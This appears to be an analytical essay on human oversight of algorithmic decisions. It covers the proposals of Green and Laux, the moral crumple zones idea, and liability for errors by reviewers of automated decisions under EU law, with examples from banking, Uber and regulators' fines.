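Ben Green argues that measuring oversight after a system has gone live is too late. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* examines 41 policy documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws, and finds that they rarely cite evidence that oversight protects anyone. When a faulty algorithm does harm, the vendor and the agency can shift responsibility to the low-level employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

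He proposes two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing why it should use an algorithm in the decision at all. It may not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it must present evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. In the second stage, the agency publishes the justification, and it may start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

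Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, sees much merit in this but doubts it can work everywhere. Deaths and injuries are fairly uncontroversial benchmarks, but people have to agree on what a good outcome is before they can prove that reviewers protect fundamental rights. Two experts may agree that a loan officer used the wrong credit record and still disagree about whether the bank treats single parents fairly. A written report with numbers could make the question of fairness look settled when it isn't.

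Green could answer that an agency shouldn't present its reviewers as a safeguard if it can't say what they should achieve. That seems right to me for the simple errors, where agencies can test reviewers and have little excuse not to. On fairness, the agency could at least publish results by group and let others debate them.

Public approval is the more doubtful half of the plan. Voters may approve a harsh system for people on benefits, so protecting those people's rights would depend on the first stage. The plan also covers only government. For a private bank, the closest equivalent is the fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act, which the bank sends to an authority that doesn't have to approve it.

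While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should require tests of human oversight. The final text has only the general testing requirements in Article 9.

### Laux's institutions of distrust

Laux starts from the same evidence but concludes that human oversight should be designed like democratic institutions. Democracies hold regular elections and let courts review governments because officials may be incompetent or dishonest. Institutions built this way can deserve trust because they don't depend on trusting the people who run them. Laux proposes six principles for oversight: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, legal accountability and transparency.

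Laux separates people who can affect a decision before it is made, such as a loan officer, from those who can only correct it later, such as an auditor. Either may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. An auditor who wants the bank to renew their contract next year has a reason to be lenient, so Laux suggests rotating auditors. But a new auditor knows less about the system, so rotation can make oversight more honest but less competent. Laux accepts such trade-offs as unavoidable.

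He argues that the two-person check for biometric identification would need a third member if the aim is better judgment, because two people are too few to gain much from combining their views. But a majority of three would let more false matches through at a stadium, so the two-person rule makes sense if its main purpose is to protect visitors from false matches.

One objection to Laux's design is that distrust can make reviewers worse. The Polish ministry distrusted its job-centre clerks and recorded every change they made, so they made hardly any. Laux could reply that the ministry watched for only one kind of mistake. A bank that examines careless agreement as closely as careless overrides leaves its officers no safe option except to read the file. The EDPS warns that extra checks may achieve little if the whole organisation shares the same bias. Laux offers only a general framework,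 designed mainly for public institutions, and thinks its effect on competence is less certain than its effect on incentives.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Some defenders of human review would keep it even if it did not reduce errors overall. Green himself cites Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis. For example, a person can recognise that an applicant missed payments while her child was in hospital, and decide not to count them. The legislators' wish for accountability and a hearing also supports keeping human review.

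The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued against a general right to a human decision because people can be as biased and opaque as machines. He prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine. An applicant who gets a human hearing but the same wrong refusal might agree with him. The strongest reply is that even a more accurate model gets some cases wrong, and those applicants need a way to show it. This supports a right to contest decisions more than it supports having an officer briefly check every file beforehand.

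The bank can also test how well contestation works. It could report how many refused applicants knew they could ask for a review, how many asked, how long they waited and how often the decision changed. It could also send in test complaints with a valid objection, such as proof of a repaid loan, and check whether the reply addresses the proof. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, calls human oversight a fundamental safeguard but finds both laws weak on the quality of oversight and on the overseers' place in an organisation. Measures like these would fill part of that gap.

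### When the reviewer takes the blame

If the officer has the last word on paper, he is also the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human nearest a complex automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. That person can take the moral and legal blame, and so protect the technology, despite having had little control over it.

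One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, and a gauge on another tank misled the operators. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about the blocked pipe where the trouble began.

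A self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to prevent it. But her job was to watch the road, and she was watching a show on her phone. American investigators criticised both her and Uber, which had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

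The driver did something wrong, so the idea of a crumple zone doesn't excuse her. It does explain why an inquiry into her conduct alone would miss that the design relied on one person to stay alert through hours in which nothing happened. Elish's case studies can't show how often people are blamed unfairly, but they can help investigators decide what to ask.

A bank can plant errors in its officers' cases to help judge whether a missed error was due to the officer or his working conditions. Suppose an officer approves a wrongful refusal based on another woman's credit record. If his colleagues catch 90% of similar planted errors under the same conditions, he may have been careless. If they catch 30%, most of them would have missed it too, and the bank should change the screen or the workload. The EDPS similarly recommends looking for the root cause after a failure, "not scapegoating".

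### Who is legally answerable

The law mostly looks past the officer to the company.

| Who | What they may face | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Controller (the bank) | GDPR fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaching Article 22; claims for compensation | The applicant must prove that the breach caused her damage |
| Deployer (also the bank) | AI Act fines once its duties apply; claims under national law | The AI Act creates no right to compensation |
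| Provider (the vendor) | AI Act fines; product liability; contract claims by the bank | Product liability doesn't cover a lost loan |
| Employee (the officer) | Discipline; in serious cases, civil or criminal liability under national law | The GDPR's duties normally fall on the employer |

A bank can't avoid the GDPR's penalties by blaming its officer. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company for violations by people acting in the course of its business, even if management didn't know about them, but the authority must show intent or negligence. In *juris* (2024), the Court held that a controller doesn't escape a claim for compensation merely because an employee ignored its instructions.

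The applicant can claim for financial loss and for non-material harm such as distress. Under *Österreichische Post* (2023), the harm doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but a breach alone isn't enough. If she lost a €2,000 deposit on the flat, she has to show that the unlawful refusal caused the loss. The bank will reply that a careful officer would have refused her as well. Evidence from the bank's re-examination of files could help her answer that argument, if she can get it.

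The revised Product Liability Directive will matter more for injuries caused by software. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link, for instance when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove but the claimant shows that it is likely.

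If an insulin pump's software calculates a dangerous dose and a nurse overlooks the warning, the nurse's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient under the directive. A product is also presumed defective if it breaches safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, and Article 14 of the AI Act is arguably such a rule. A pump that gives the nurse no workable way to intervene could therefore be presumed defective for that reason alone.

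The directive doesn't help the loan applicant, because purely financial loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault and causation in other cases. It announced the proposal's withdrawal in February 2025, and Bauer sees no successor. According to Laux, the draft appeared not to apply when a human overseer came between the AI's output and the damage. On that reading, an applicant whose officer followed a bad score would have got no help from the directive even if it had passed. Presumably the drafters thought the victim could sue over the human's mistake in the ordinary way. But Wilson and colleagues argue that this exclusion would have rewarded companies for claiming to have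 a human in the loop, however little that person did.

Bauer instead suggests a contract in which the provider promises to pay if its human backup fails. This would be costly for a provider whose backup exists only on paper. The payment has to be large because some failures are never discovered. If the work is worth €100,000 and the client can prove only half of the failures, the provider must pay €200,000 for each proven failure to compensate the client fully on average. The model is theoretical, Bauer owns a compliance consultancy, and courts may refuse to enforce such sums. The money would also go to the bank rather than the applicant, who isn't a party to the contract.

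### What regulators have punished so far

The clearest fines concern companies that offered no proper review or explanation. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million. Among other failings, the company had no procedure for riders to obtain human intervention or contest its algorithms' decisions, including those that cut them off from work. The authority fined it another €5 million in 2024, again partly because riders lacked these safeguards.

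A bank's software rejected a credit card application from a man with a good credit score and a high regular income. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about scoring. Berlin's data protection authority fined the bank €300,000 in 2023, partly because a customer who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can't meaningfully contest it.

None of these decisions depended on how many errors a reviewer caught. The Uber ruling came closer, but it too relied on a lack of evidence about the reviewers rather than a measurement of the errors they caught. Regulators can't fine anyone under Article 14 of the AI Act before December 2027.

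This gives companies a reason not to test their oversight. If a bank tests its officers and finds a catch rate of 45%, a regulator or an applicant's lawyer could use the result against it, especially if the bank then changes nothing. Regulators could correct this by asking every deployer of a high-risk system for its test results, and by treating the absence of any test as worse than a mediocre score with a plan to improve it.
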